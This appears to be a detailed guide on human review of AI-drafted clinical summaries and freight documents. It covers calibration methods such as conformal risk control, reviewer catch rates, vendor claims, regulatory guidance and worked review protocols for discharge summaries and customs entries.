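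The rule also depends on having a reviewer free for every item that qualifies. When time is short, reviewing the riskiest items first is not always the best choice. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a queue of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to review only 20%. They ranked the answers once by estimated risk alone and once by risk multiplied by how fixable and how serious the error was. Both rankings put almost the same number of wrong answers in the top 20%, but the evidence could directly correct about 43 of those selected by risk alone, compared with about 102 of those selected by the second ranking.

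Despite this gain, the second ranking left more harm in place than the risk ranking did when errors were weighted by severity. The fixable errors were mostly wrong numbers, and in one breakdown by error type, the second ranking sent no answers with an overstated scope to a reviewer, although the researchers rated those as more serious. The researchers also set the fixability values themselves and had no human reviewers to check them against.

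### Setting a limit on missed errors

Few clinics can put a dollar figure on a wrong drug in a note, but they can more easily say how often they would tolerate an unflagged error. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that turns such a limit into a threshold using a set of labelled documents, called the calibration set.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a project of Stanford and Google DeepMind, applies it to medical summaries. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence of the summary five times as supported by the source (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). CARE averages the five ratings and flags the sentence if the average is at or below a threshold, λ.

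In one consultation from the study, the patient was a 58-year-old man with heart failure. The 33-sentence summary included an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report changes, which the source did not support. That sentence scored 0.10 because one rating was "partly supported" and four were "unsupported". With λ at 0.70, CARE flagged both unsupported sentences in the summary and four supported ones.

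To set λ, CARE needs a way of counting failures. A document has a loss of 1 if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence that the system did not flag, and a loss of 0 otherwise. CARE then chooses the smallest λ, and so the fewest flags, for which

n/(n + 1) × observed loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

Here n is the number of calibration documents, and the observed loss is the share of them with an unflagged hallucination. If n = 99, the target is 15% and m documents have an unflagged hallucination, the left side equals (m + 1)/100, so m can be at most 14. The developer starts with λ at 0 and raises it in steps of 0.01 until no more than 14 of the 99 documents have an unflagged hallucination.

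The added 1/(n + 1) counts the next, unlabelled document as a miss. Together with the 99 calibration documents, it makes 100. If at most 15 of these have an unflagged hallucination, and each is equally likely to be the new one, the new one has at most a 15% chance of being a miss. The added term matters mainly when there are few calibration documents. With 20, the rule allows two misses, while a plain 15% limit would allow three. With five, no threshold can satisfy the rule, because even zero misses gives 1/6, which is more than 15%.

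The proof relies on the fact that raising λ only adds flags, so it can't cause a miss in a document that had none. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the true loss can far exceed the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of those cases. It shows that the underlying requirement is stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one document hardly changes the outcome.

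*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the 15% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new documents. A hospital calibrates on only one set, so an unlucky draw could leave it with a threshold that misses more than 15% for as long as the threshold is in use.

The other problem is that the 15% is a share of all documents, including those with no errors. In the census of AI scribe notes by Fox and colleagues, 31.3% had a verified failure. If hallucinations were that common, a system could meet a 15% target while leaving an unflagged hallucination in nearly half of the faulty notes. If only 14% of notes were faulty, it could meet the target without flagging anything.

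### Why omissions need two thresholds

To find omissions, CARE scores the source's sentences instead of the summary's. The judge rates how important each sentence is and whether the summary covers it. CARE shows a sentence to the reviewer if it seems both important enough and likely enough to be missing from the summary. The loss is the fraction of a document's true omissions that CARE fails to show.

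The miss rate can exceed the allowed limit if the importance threshold is calibrated alone and the coverage test is added afterwards, an easier way to cut down on reading. Suppose the limit is 15% and the importance threshold lets through 17 of 20 true omissions, which just meets it. The coverage test then hides sentences that the judge marks as already in the summary. If the judge is wrong about four of the 17, the reviewer sees 13, and the miss rate is 35%. Bedi and colleagues tried this shortcut on five sets of documents, and the miss rate was between 18.8% and 49.8%.

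Dropping the coverage test would restore the guarantee, but the reviewer would then have to read every important sentence, whether or not the summary contains it. On consultations, those sentences made up 57.3% of the source, compared with the 29.3% to be read when CARE used both tests.

CARE therefore sets the thresholds as a pair. Each threshold can take 21 values, which gives 441 possible pairs. Before looking at any results, the developer lists the pairs roughly from the most permissive to the strictest. CARE goes through them in that order, using a statistical test to check whether the calibration data rule out a miss rate above 15%, and stops at the first pair that fails. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that gives reviewers the least to read.

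This gives a stronger guarantee than the rule for hallucinations. With 95% confidence, the average miss rate for this pair of thresholds is at most 15%. This method also needs more data, because the test can't reach 95% confidence with fewer than 19 calibration documents, even if there are no misses. Below that number, CARE shows the reviewer the entire source. Reviewers have less to read when there are more calibration documents. For consultations, the average number of source sentences shown fell from 34 with 25 calibration documents to about 17 with 75.

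### Flag recall and workload on five datasets

Bedi and colleagues ran CARE with a 15% target on summaries of five kinds of document and averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test sets. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so flag recall here is the share of GPT-5-identified errors that CARE flagged.

| Source documents | Summary sentences flagged | Flag recall, hallucinations | Source sentences shown | Flag recall, omissions |
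|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 3.7 (13.7%) | 87.5% | 15.2 (29.3%) | 88.7% |
| Hospital stays | 2.3 (13.5%) | 85.7% | 71.4 (62.0%) | 89.5% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 1.2 (24.4%) | 82.9% | 2.1 (26.4%) | 90.4% |
| Multi-note records for discharge summaries | 8.1 (22.6%) | 94.9% | 235.8 (65.7%) | 90.9% |
| Biomedical articles | 1.0 (7.7%) | 86.2% | 122.4 (72.2%) | 92.1% |

On average, both kinds of miss stayed below 15% on every dataset. The hallucination flags look practical because a reviewer gets between one and eight sentences to check, and the published error rates imply that roughly a fifth to a half of them are unsupported.

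The omission flags are practical only for short documents. For a discharge summary, CARE shows 236 of about 358 source sentences, and highlighting two thirds of a record does little to direct the reviewer's attention. About 19% of the sentences shown repeat others already shown, because clinicians copy text between notes. For hospital stays, GPT-5 found about 17 omissions per document in a sample of 16 documents. CARE shows 71 sentences for these, so roughly one in five is a real omission.

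Calibration helped even where it changed the threshold only slightly. With the judge's threshold at the default of 0.5, 18.3% of consultation summaries had an unflagged hallucination. Calibration cut this to 12.2% by raising the share of flagged sentences from 11.7% to 13.7%. The default failed to meet the 15% target in five of seven combinations of detector and dataset.

A poor judge can still meet the target by flagging far too many sentences. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own machines, met it by flagging every sentence. Withholding whole summaries is also wasteful. Two rules that did this under the same target rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many with no hallucination.

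### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee is an average over all documents, so a clinic can meet it while doing much worse for one group of patients, such as those with long records. The omission target limits the fraction of omissions missed, so a record with dozens of omissions can meet it with several unflagged. CARE left at least one omission unflagged in 56% of biomedical articles, 63% of hospital stays and 94% of discharge records. In consultations, which have few omissions, the average miss rate was 5.7%, but CARE missed every omission in the worst 1% of documents.

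Calibration also assumes that new documents resemble the calibration set. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on the shorter discharge records and tested on the longer ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination. Thresholds for omissions worked better across datasets, with the miss rate exceeding 15% in only one of 20 cases, and only slightly. When GPT-5 replaced Llama for the consultation summaries, recalibration kept the miss rate within the target, but the share of sentences flagged rose from 13.7% to 62%. A clinic whose vendor swaps the model would therefore need to recalibrate, and its reviewers' workload might quadruple.

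Errors in the labels are harder to notice. The system controls only the hallucinations that GPT-5 detects, and in the consultations GPT-5 detected only about half of those that clinicians marked. CARE flagged many of the others anyway. Across 46 documents, it flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinations that two clinicians marked, or 88%, but most of those documents had also been used to set the thresholds. The clinicians also disagreed about omissions. CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions in consultations by one clinician's labels and 21%, well above the target, by the other's.

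When the researchers removed half of the hallucination labels at random before calibrating, the share of documents with a miss rose to between 17% and 26%. When they instead removed labels for hallucinations that the judge would also have overlooked, the share reached 27% on discharge records. The second case is more realistic, because the labelling model and the judge come from the same family.

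A clinic can use its reviewers' decisions instead of depending on a model's labels. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) did this for records of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, a model decided whether the patient had started a new line of treatment. The system grouped similar changes and estimated its confidence from how often clinicians had overturned the model's decision on that kind of change. It then multiplied the confidences for each patient, so six decisions at 95% each give only a 74% chance that the whole history is right. Clinicians first reviewed the patients with the lowest combined confidence.

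In simulations on 136 patients, clinicians had to review 44.6% of cases before the share of patients with an uncorrected error fell to 5%, compared with 62.2% when the model's stated confidence set the order and 81.9% when the order was random. The simulation treated the clinicians' answers as correct, so it again assumed that reviewers catch every error. If a clinic's reviewers missed errors, more would remain after the same amount of work, and the clinic's confidence estimates would be based on flawed decisions.

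### Releasing fields without review

For financial documents, the natural limit is on the error rate among the fields that nobody checks, and *Perception, Layout, and Validation* uses this limit. Its system releases a field without review if the field scores above a threshold. A test on labelled fields sets that threshold so that the share of wrong values among the released fields stays within the target.

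A stricter threshold can increase the share of released fields that are wrong, so the simpler conformal rule does not work here. For example, if the system releases a wrong field with a score of 95 and a correct one with a score of 90, half of the released fields are wrong. Raising the threshold to 93 holds back the correct field, so the only field released is the wrong one.

The table gives the share of fields that the best version of the system could release at three targets.

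| Documents | Up to 5% wrong | Up to 10% wrong | Up to 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

With the models' own stated confidence as the score, the system could release only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields at the 10% target. The combined score is much better, but 10% is a loose limit for anything with legal or financial consequences. The real invoices had about ten labelled fields each, so with the combined score the system would release about five per invoice. If one in ten released fields were wrong and the errors were independent, 41% of invoices would go forward with at least one unchecked wrong value.

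The same result looks better when reported as flag recall, the share of all errors sent to a reviewer. Nearly half of the fields on the real invoices were wrong to begin with, so out of 1,000 fields the system would release about 494, with up to 49 errors among them, and send roughly 90% of all errors to a reviewer. A buyer comparing this system with CARE would have to notice that this system limits errors among released fields, while CARE limits documents with a missed error.

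For the most important fields, a test that finds no errors is strong evidence only if the sample is large. Lonkar calculates that a company wanting 95% confidence that fewer than one declared value in 1,000 is wrong would have to check about 2,995 values and find no errors. Even this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and invoices from one supplier tend to share the same mistakes. Lonkar also limits the number of items sent for review to what reviewers can handle. If no threshold meets both the error limit and the review limit, the company should not automate the field, and it should not loosen the error limit after seeing the test results.

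### How many errors remain after review

All of these methods control what reaches a reviewer. What leaves the building depends on the catch rate too. Let p now stand for the share of drafts with an error, r for flag recall, c₁ for the catch rate on flagged errors and c₂ for the catch rate on unflagged ones. If each faulty draft has one error, the residual error rate is

p × [r × (1 − c₁) + (1 − r) × (1 − c₂)]

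If 100 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, a system with a flag recall of 85%, close to what CARE achieved for hallucinations in hospital stays, flags 85 of them. If it also flags 15% of the 900 correct summaries, or 135, reviewers get 220 in total. Nobody reads the other 780, so c₂ is 0 and the 15 wrong summaries among them go out uncorrected.

If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they are shown, they correct 51 and leave 34. Adding the 15 unflagged errors gives 49 wrong summaries, a residual error rate of 4.9%. If reviewers catch only a third, about 72 summaries remain wrong. The table shows how many errors would remain if the flags were better.

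| Flag recall | Errors left, catch rate 60% | Errors left, catch rate 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 49 | 72 |
| 95% | 43 | 68 |
| 100% | 40 | 67 |

With the weaker reviewers, whose catch rate is a third, perfect flags would remove only five more errors. Raising their catch rate to 60% would remove 23 more without changing the threshold. CARE's small clinician study is one of the few attempts to measure what reviewers do with such flags.

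Of the 780 unflagged summaries, which nobody reads, 15 (1.9%) are wrong. At $4 a review and $400 an error, the break-even error rate is 1.7% if reviewers catch 60% of errors. By the cost rule, the clinic should then review even the unflagged summaries, spending $3,120 to prevent $3,600 in losses. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, the break-even rate is 3%, and the unflagged summaries should go out unread. The argument for reviewing everything therefore depends on reviewers still catching 60% of errors when 51 of every 52 summaries they read are correct.

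## How review is organised for clinical documents

AI scribe notes usually get full review, in which the clinician who saw the patient reads, corrects and signs the draft, and nobody else checks it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes three other arrangements. The MHRA regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, and its AI Airlock scheme tests AI products together with their developers, who wrote the case studies.

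| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they can open | What they may do | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician signs every note | The clinician who saw the patient | The transcript or recording, if the system still has it | Accept, edit or discard the draft | The signature and, in some products, the edits |
| Dedicated reviewer (Secure Reports, from TORTUS) | A clinical administrator, after the event | Transcript, note and any text the clinician typed in, for up to 14 days | Identify errors and help to improve the product | Quality scores (the system deletes the documents after review) |
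| Guided review (Safe Summarisation, from NHS England) | A clinician or administrator | The patient's notes, beside the summary | Accept each section, or send it to a clinician to edit or rewrite | How much users edit, and their comments |
| Automatic correction (The Shell, from TORTUS) | Software, then the clinician | For the software, the transcript and typed-in text | Software removes or rewrites passages, then the clinician edits and approves | The share of each note that the source supports |

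### When the treating clinician signs

Avant's *Artificial Intelligence for medical documentation*, a factsheet from an Australian medical insurer, lists four tasks for the clinician: check the note's accuracy, correct mistakes, add non-verbal cues and save it to the record. Clinicians need to add information because the microphone misses much of what matters in a consultation. RACGP's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*, from the Australian college of general practitioners, gives scan reports, recent discharge summaries, readings from devices and the patient's body language as examples. Only someone who was in the room can correct gaps such as a missing description of how the patient spoke. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in California, told KFF Health News that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that the scribe struggles to pick this up (HealthDay (2026) carried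 the story).

The clinician may have little to check the note against. Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, explains that most scribe systems delete the recording and the note after a set period, and according to Avant some never keep a recording. A clinician who later wonders whether the patient said "ibuprofen" has only memory to rely on. Biro and Salvador (2025), in *Understanding the AI Wave*, point out that people retain information better when they produce it themselves, so clinicians may remember less about a visit when software wrote the note.

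Participants in an MHRA workshop suggested that developers may need to store the audio, which they regarded as the legal ground truth. Storing it for longer would add to patients' existing privacy worries about scribes.

A signature records that a clinician released the note, but it doesn't show that they read it. Abridge, which supplies Boyer's employer, told KFF Health News that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. Bala (2026) reports in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that physicians in the UC Davis pilot signed nearly 15% of notes without changing a word. Some of those notes were presumably fine and others may have gone unread, but the edit log doesn't show which.

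### Reviewers who were not in the room

Published accounts of dedicated reviewers who correct notes before they are signed are hard to find. The closest arrangement is Secure Reports, run by TORTUS, a British AI scribe company whose staff wrote the study by Asgari and colleagues. The software scores each note against its transcript. When a score falls below a threshold, a designated clinical administrator can read both documents. The system deletes them as soon as the review ends.

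This is flagged-only review, but it happens afterwards and outside the clinician's workflow. By the time the administrator finds a wrong dose, the note may already be in the patient's record. The administrator also can't verify every finding from a transcript. If the note records a soft abdomen but nobody mentioned the abdomen aloud, the clinician may have examined it without commenting, or the model may have invented the finding.

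NHS England's Safe Summarisation is a prototype for guided review. It drafts summaries of hospital stays from the notes staff wrote during the stay. A language model first copies quotes for each of four sections, and software checks that the quotes match the notes word for word. Further model calls turn the quotes into a summary and then list points for the user to check, such as possible errors in the summary or inconsistencies in the notes. These points serve the same purpose as flags, but they aren't strictly flags because they don't depend on a score and a threshold.

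The user sees the summary, the points to check and the notes together. For each section, the user accepts the text, sends it to a clinician for editing or has a clinician rewrite it from scratch. An administrator can therefore pass a doubtful section to a clinician without holding up the others.

The quotes should make false statements easier to trace, but they don't help much with omissions. If the model doesn't copy out a sentence about a penicillin allergy, the step that writes the summary never receives it. A reviewer who reads only the summary and the points to check could easily miss the allergy too.

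A related NHS England project logged edit depth, the number of changes a user makes before accepting a summary. Edit depth rose after a new model produced worse drafts, so a rise can indicate a decline in quality. A fall could mean either that the drafts have improved or that users have stopped reading them closely. NHS England acknowledges in its case study that the main tests used synthetic notes and involved no clinicians working under time pressure.

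### Correcting the draft before the clinician sees it

TORTUS also tries to remove errors before the clinician reads the note. Its blog post *Hardening The Shell* argues that flagging errors only gives busy clinicians more work. The company's system, The Shell, compares the note with the transcript and anything the clinician typed in. It deletes or rewrites each unsupported passage, and checks any rewritten text again before adding it to the note. The clinician must still review the note before filing it.

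Customers can choose between three modes. The simple mode deletes every unsupported passage. The dynamic mode limits the delay by rewriting no more than a fixed number of passages per note. The complete mode uses more elaborate corrections and takes longer.

Deleting a hallucination can create an omission. In the company's example, a patient takes paracetamol "when needed" for headaches, but the note records 500 mg twice daily. Deleting the line removes the false dose but also the fact that the patient takes paracetamol.

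TORTUS ran The Shell in the background on more than 150,000 consultations in which its detectors had found unsupported claims. Clinicians received the original notes, so this tested the software, not human review. The company reports that it detected 193,410 hallucinations, that The Shell reduced them by 92.7%, and that it resolved all unsupported claims in 81% of the affected consultations.

These figures are inconsistent. A 92.7% reduction would leave about 14,100 of the 193,410 hallucinations, but if 19% of 150,000 consultations still had at least one, at least 28,500 must have remained. A later version of the post, by Khalil in *Hardening The Shell*, has a chart showing a fall from 81,253 hallucinations to 5,919, which is a 92.7% reduction. But 81,253 hallucinations are too few for 150,000 consultations to have had at least one each, so the chart must describe a smaller set. The same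 version also puts the number of consultations at 130,000 in one place and 150,000 in another. The 81% figure is more credible, since it agrees with the company's statement that the share of notes free of hallucinations rose from about a third to 86%.

In the company's own results, one in five affected consultations still had unsupported content in the final note. This contradicts another promise in the post, that no such content reaches the note in any mode.

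The larger problem is that the same detectors find the errors, approve the corrections and supply the counts. If they miss a hallucination, The Shell doesn't correct it and the company doesn't count it. If they detected 70% of all hallucinations, removing 92.7% of those would remove only 65% of the total, but the reported figure would still be 92.7%. The software might also delete a true statement because of a false alarm and record this as a success.

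NHS England found a similar problem when it added an invented disease to its synthetic notes and the automatic judge detected no change. One explanation was that the judge and the summariser were both language models with no prior information about the disease, so neither could detect a problem.

TORTUS compared its notes with those of three competitors on 50 general practice consultations. It found that 86% of its own notes were free of hallucinations, compared with 74% for the closest competitor, a difference of six notes. If TORTUS scored the notes with the same detectors that its software uses for editing, only its own notes had already been edited to pass the test.

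The company's chapter in the MHRA report describes a smaller effect. When TORTUS switched on The Shell and a second safeguard in real consultations, the share of unsupported passages fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, a cut of 63%. A language model then classified which unsupported passages could plausibly affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. The share of notes with at least one of these passages fell from 39% to 20%.

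One test note recorded that a patient had never been exposed to asbestos at work, which the transcript did not support. That error could lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease caused by the patient's job. If a fifth of notes contain an error this important after correction, the clinician's review is still essential. That 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with the blog post's claim that only 14% of corrected notes contain any hallucination, unless the two counts use different definitions.

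### What official guidance asks of the reviewer

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) states most directly that the clinician remains responsible for the note's quality and accuracy. The Commission tells clinicians to review the draft for hallucinations, missing information, over-summarisation and bias related to the patient's characteristics, ideally as soon as the consultation ends. That timing makes sense if the recording may soon be unavailable. The Commission also tells clinicians to label records that AI helped to write, and to report near misses as well as actual harm.

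The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) says clinicians should be ready to explain to patients that they review the output. A patient may agree to be recorded partly because of that assurance, so a clinician who then signs the note without reading it breaks the assurance as well as taking a risk. HPCA, which supports health regulators in New South Wales, asks clinicians in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* whether they have allowed time in their schedules to check and correct notes.

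Biro and Salvador wrote their brief for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, but it is not the agency's official position. They describe the clinician as the "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises what the AI produces, but question whether people do this reliably, given automation bias. They recommend that hospitals define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to incident reports, train staff in each tool's known weaknesses and compare its performance with the vendor's figures. They also suggest letting patients review AI-assisted content, because patients may spot errors that the clinician missed.

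The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that human oversight may be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a product. Developers who rely on human review to reduce risk should therefore monitor whether it still works, perhaps by tracking review time and how much reviewers edit. The MHRA states that the report is not formal guidance.

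The regulator's expert committee also discussed how accurate automatic transcription should be. Some members wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. One proposal was to judge products on the severity of errors as well as their frequency.

In the United States, reviewers get little help from federal rules. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people use technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told KFF Health News in May 2026 that no federal safeguard was in place to vet scribe software. ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, has since relaxed its requirements in the rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect on 28 December. The certification programme is voluntary and applies to developers, not to the clinicians who sign notes.

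According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC's HTI-5 rule removes 14 of 60 certification criteria, far fewer than the 34 that ONC had proposed to remove. Developers of decision-support tools will also no longer have to provide "source attributes", which are information for users on how a tool was designed and tested, or meet the programme's risk-management requirements for predictive tools. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may never have fallen under either requirement. Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, medical device rules and discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

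PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that Rhode Island requires a review of the note and notice to the patient, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read. In a survey of 3,151 physicians that PYMNTS cites, nearly half described their institution's AI policies as "still evolving".

### A protocol for a discharge summary

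The Australian Commission lists what a reviewer should look for, but not where to start or what counts as a completed check, so each hospital has to decide those points itself. The protocol below is one way to do so for discharge summaries, though nobody has tested it.

Discharge summaries have one advantage over scribe notes because their source, the patient's written record, is still available after two weeks. The reviewer can therefore start each check from the record and look for the matching line in the draft, as the fact-by-fact pipeline does with transcripts. The reviewer first checks the items where an error could do the most harm, before getting tired or being interrupted.

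| Check | Open first | Confirm in the draft | If the record can't settle a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allergies | Allergy record and admission note | Every allergy and reaction; a source for "none known" | Hold the summary and ask the patient or ward pharmacist |
| 2. Drugs and doses | Discharge prescription and the list of drugs on admission | Name, dose and frequency; what staff started, changed or stopped, and why | Hold the summary and ask the prescriber |
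| 3. Examination findings | Ward-round notes, nursing notes and test results | That someone carried out each examination, and when | Delete the finding |
| 4. Follow-up | Ward-round plans, referrals and results still awaited | Each action, with a date and a person responsible | Hold the summary and ask the team that made the plan |

The reviewer checks allergies first because a false "none known" could lead the next prescriber to give a dangerous drug, and that prescriber would have little reason to question it. Drug errors can take effect the day the patient goes home. A false examination finding usually does harm more slowly, by misleading whoever makes the next diagnosis. Missed follow-up can be just as serious, but there is often some time to correct it. After these four checks, the reviewer reads the summary once from beginning to end.

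A flag obliges the reviewer to open the source before changing or accepting the passage. The reviewer then records one of four outcomes and the document that supports it:

- **Confirmed:** the record supports the passage as written.
- **Corrected:** the record supports something else, and the reviewer has changed the passage to match.
- **Removed:** nothing in the record supports the passage, and deleting it is safe.
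- **Escalated:** the record is silent or contradicts itself on a point that matters, so the reviewer has asked a named person.

The software should require anyone dismissing a flag to choose an outcome. It should also block signing while a flag on allergies, drugs or follow-up is unresolved, although signing deadlines limit how long a summary can wait. Reviewers can safely delete an unsupported examination finding, because the next doctor can examine the patient again, but they shouldn't delete a doubtful appointment, since the patient might then never be seen.

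The reviewer applies the same four checks to unflagged passages. If software has already corrected the draft, the reviewer should see the original wording and treat each change as a flag.

Suppose a draft summarises a woman's five-day hospital stay for pneumonia. It has no allergy section, and no flag marks the omission. The reviewer checks the allergy record first, finds that penicillin once gave her a rash, and adds this to the draft.

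The system has flagged "metformin 1 g twice daily" in a patient's AI summary. That was her dose on admission, but the discharge prescription has 500 mg twice daily and no note explains the difference. The reviewer escalates the flag to the prescriber rather than guessing which dose is right. The prescriber explains that the dose was halved because her kidney function had worsened. The reviewer corrects the line and includes the reason, so that her family doctor doesn't raise the dose again.

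A second flag marks the statement that her chest was clear on the day she went home. The last recorded examination, two days earlier, found crackles at the base of the left lung. The reviewer replaces the statement with that finding and its date.

The ward-round note from the third day includes a plan for another chest X-ray in six weeks. The draft omits it, again without a flag. The reviewer adds the X-ray and the name of the doctor who will order it, then signs the summary and reports the missing allergy and the wrong dose as near misses. If the reviewer had checked only the two flags, the summary would have gone out without the penicillin allergy or the X-ray.

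## How review is organised for logistics documents

The reviewer of a discharge summary has to search a long record for the line that supports each statement. In freight, the same fact often appears on three or four documents, so software can compare them before a person looks at anything. A sea shipment typically involves these five:

| Document | Who prepares it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
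| Commercial invoice | Seller | Goods, quantities, prices and terms of sale |
| Packing list | Seller | Number of packages, with the contents and weight of each |
| Bill of lading | Carrier or its agent | Receipt of the goods, the ports, the gross weight (goods plus packaging) and who may collect them |
| Dangerous goods declaration | Shipper, for hazardous goods only | Type of hazard, packaging and weight |
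| Customs entry | Importer or customs broker | Tariff code, value, country of origin and duty owed |

Software drafts the customs entry from the other four documents. A wrong tariff code can change the duty, and a hazard missing from the declaration could lead a crew to stow batteries beside something flammable.

### From page to field

*MADP*, the pipeline in which several models can read the same page, was built for invoices and delivery notes. An image classifier identifies the supplier and document type from the top 40% of the page. A splitter separates documents scanned into one file, and a parser turns each page into text with its tables intact. A language model then extracts the fields, and a final program checks them.

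On 100 documents from a live deployment, a language model given the PDF directly got every required field right in 60% of cases. Sorting, splitting and parsing the documents first raised this to 90%, and automatic checks then raised it to 92.5%.

One such check is whether the value appears in the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a program that looks for the exact text, then for a close match, and then for the value near an expected label such as "Amount Due". A value that appears nowhere on the page is probably a hallucination. The label search helps catch a net total mistaken for the gross total, because the net total is also on the invoice but next to a different label.

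A language model can also turn the extracted fields into a short summary for a customer or warehouse. Staff can check it against the fields, though any mistake in the fields will carry over into the summary.

### Checking one document against another

Many fields on an invoice can be checked against each other. Quantity times price should equal the line total, the line totals should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. Fields can also be checked across documents. For example, the packing list and the bill of lading should show the same number of packages and the same gross weight. Clinical prose has few relations like these, so arithmetic can't show that a patient takes ibuprofen rather than nifedipine.

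Agreement between documents is weaker evidence when one was copied from another. If the seller puts the wrong weight on the packing list and the carrier's agent copies it onto the bill of lading, the two will match. *MADP* raises a field's confidence to near certainty when the checks within a document pass, even if the model's original confidence was only moderate. That is reasonable for a total that fits the arithmetic, but an arithmetic check won't catch an invoice uploaded for the wrong shipment, because its sums will also be correct.

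Checks also cover only the requirements that a person or model has turned into a rule. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*, tested how much this leaves out. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents documents that meet its terms. The terms are written in free text and may require, for example, that the bill of lading name a certain party or carry the words "freight prepaid". A language model converted the terms into separate checks, which ordinary software ran on 345 real cases.

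The model identified 93% of the requirements in the categories the system covered, and those categories included 92% of all requirements, so about one requirement in seven got no check. Even when people wrote the checks correctly by hand, the software disagreed with human judgement on 182 requirements. Two outside experts reviewed all 182 and found no mistake in the human labels. The real error rate would probably be higher, because the test used document values that people had already verified, which excluded errors from misread pages.

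Raw accuracy on the final decision can be misleading, since a rule that approved every case without examining anything scored highest. An "all checks passed" message can be just as uninformative, because it doesn't show the reviewer which requirements had no check.

### One shipment, from scan to filing

Suppose a US importer buys 1,200 rechargeable work lamps at $40 each, packed in 300 cartons. The lamps contain lithium-ion batteries large enough to need a dangerous goods declaration. The importer sends the four source documents to a customs broker, whose software drafts the entry and scores each field. The threshold is 85, and the software sets a field's score to zero if two documents give different values for it. The table shows the scores before any are set to zero.

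| Field | What the software produced | Score | Cross-document check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice total | $48,000 | 96 | 1,200 × $40 = $48,000 | Accepted |
| Cartons | 300 | 94 | All documents agree | Accepted |
| Buyer | "Harlow Tool Co." and "Harlow Tool Company" | 91 | Names match once "Co." becomes "Company" | Accepted |
| Gross weight | 4,860 kg on the packing list, 4,680 kg on the bill of lading | 97 and 96 | Differ by 180 kg | Flagged |
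| Tariff code | 8513.10.20 (flashlights) | 58 | No document gives a US code | Flagged |

The two flagged fields go into the exception queue, the list of items waiting for a person to review, and the software holds the entry. Confidence scores alone would have missed the weight problem, because both figures are clearly printed and the software read them correctly. The mistake is in one of the documents.

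Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer a compact set of evidence with each value: the exact printed text, its place on the page, any rule that changed its format, the confidence score and the result of any consistency check. An entry clerk who opens the weight item would therefore see both figures beside images of the two pages.

The packing list gives a weight of 16.2 kg per carton, or 4,860 kg for all 300, and the dangerous goods declaration also gives 4,860 kg. The bill of lading probably has two digits swapped, but the seller wrote both of the other documents, so their agreement is weak evidence. The clerk asks the freight forwarder, who finds the container's weighing record and confirms 4,860 kg. The carrier corrects the bill of lading, and the clerk enters the confirmed weight.

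The licensed broker reviews the tariff code. Customs authorities classify goods under the Harmonized System, which *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Chen, 2026) describes as the common nomenclature of more than 200 customs administrations. The first six digits of a code mean the same in every country that uses the system, and each country can add more digits, as the US does with its ten-digit codes.

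Here the first six digits, 8513.10, are not in doubt, because they cover portable lamps with their own power source. The next two digits distinguish flashlights from other lamps. If the duty is 12.5% on flashlights and 3.5% on other lamps, the importer owes either $6,000 or $1,680.

The invoice lists the product only as "LED work light", so the broker asks for the product sheet and searches the US database of past customs rulings. The lamp stands on the floor and lights a whole work area, unlike a flashlight, which is handheld and throws a beam. The broker therefore changes the code to 8513.10.40, records the reason and files the entry. Filing deadlines limit how long these steps can take.

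A reviewer can't settle the tariff code by finding the right document, as they can with the weight. *HSCodeComp* (2025) describes tariff rules with vague wording and exceptions that refer to other headings. In *ATLAS* (2025), the best model got all ten digits right for 40% of 200 products, though that result is more than a year old and newer models may do much better. Chen's system, which classifies goods under the Chinese tariff, quotes the official notes behind each step, so a reviewer can check the reasoning one step at a time. This is easier than judging a code with no explanation.

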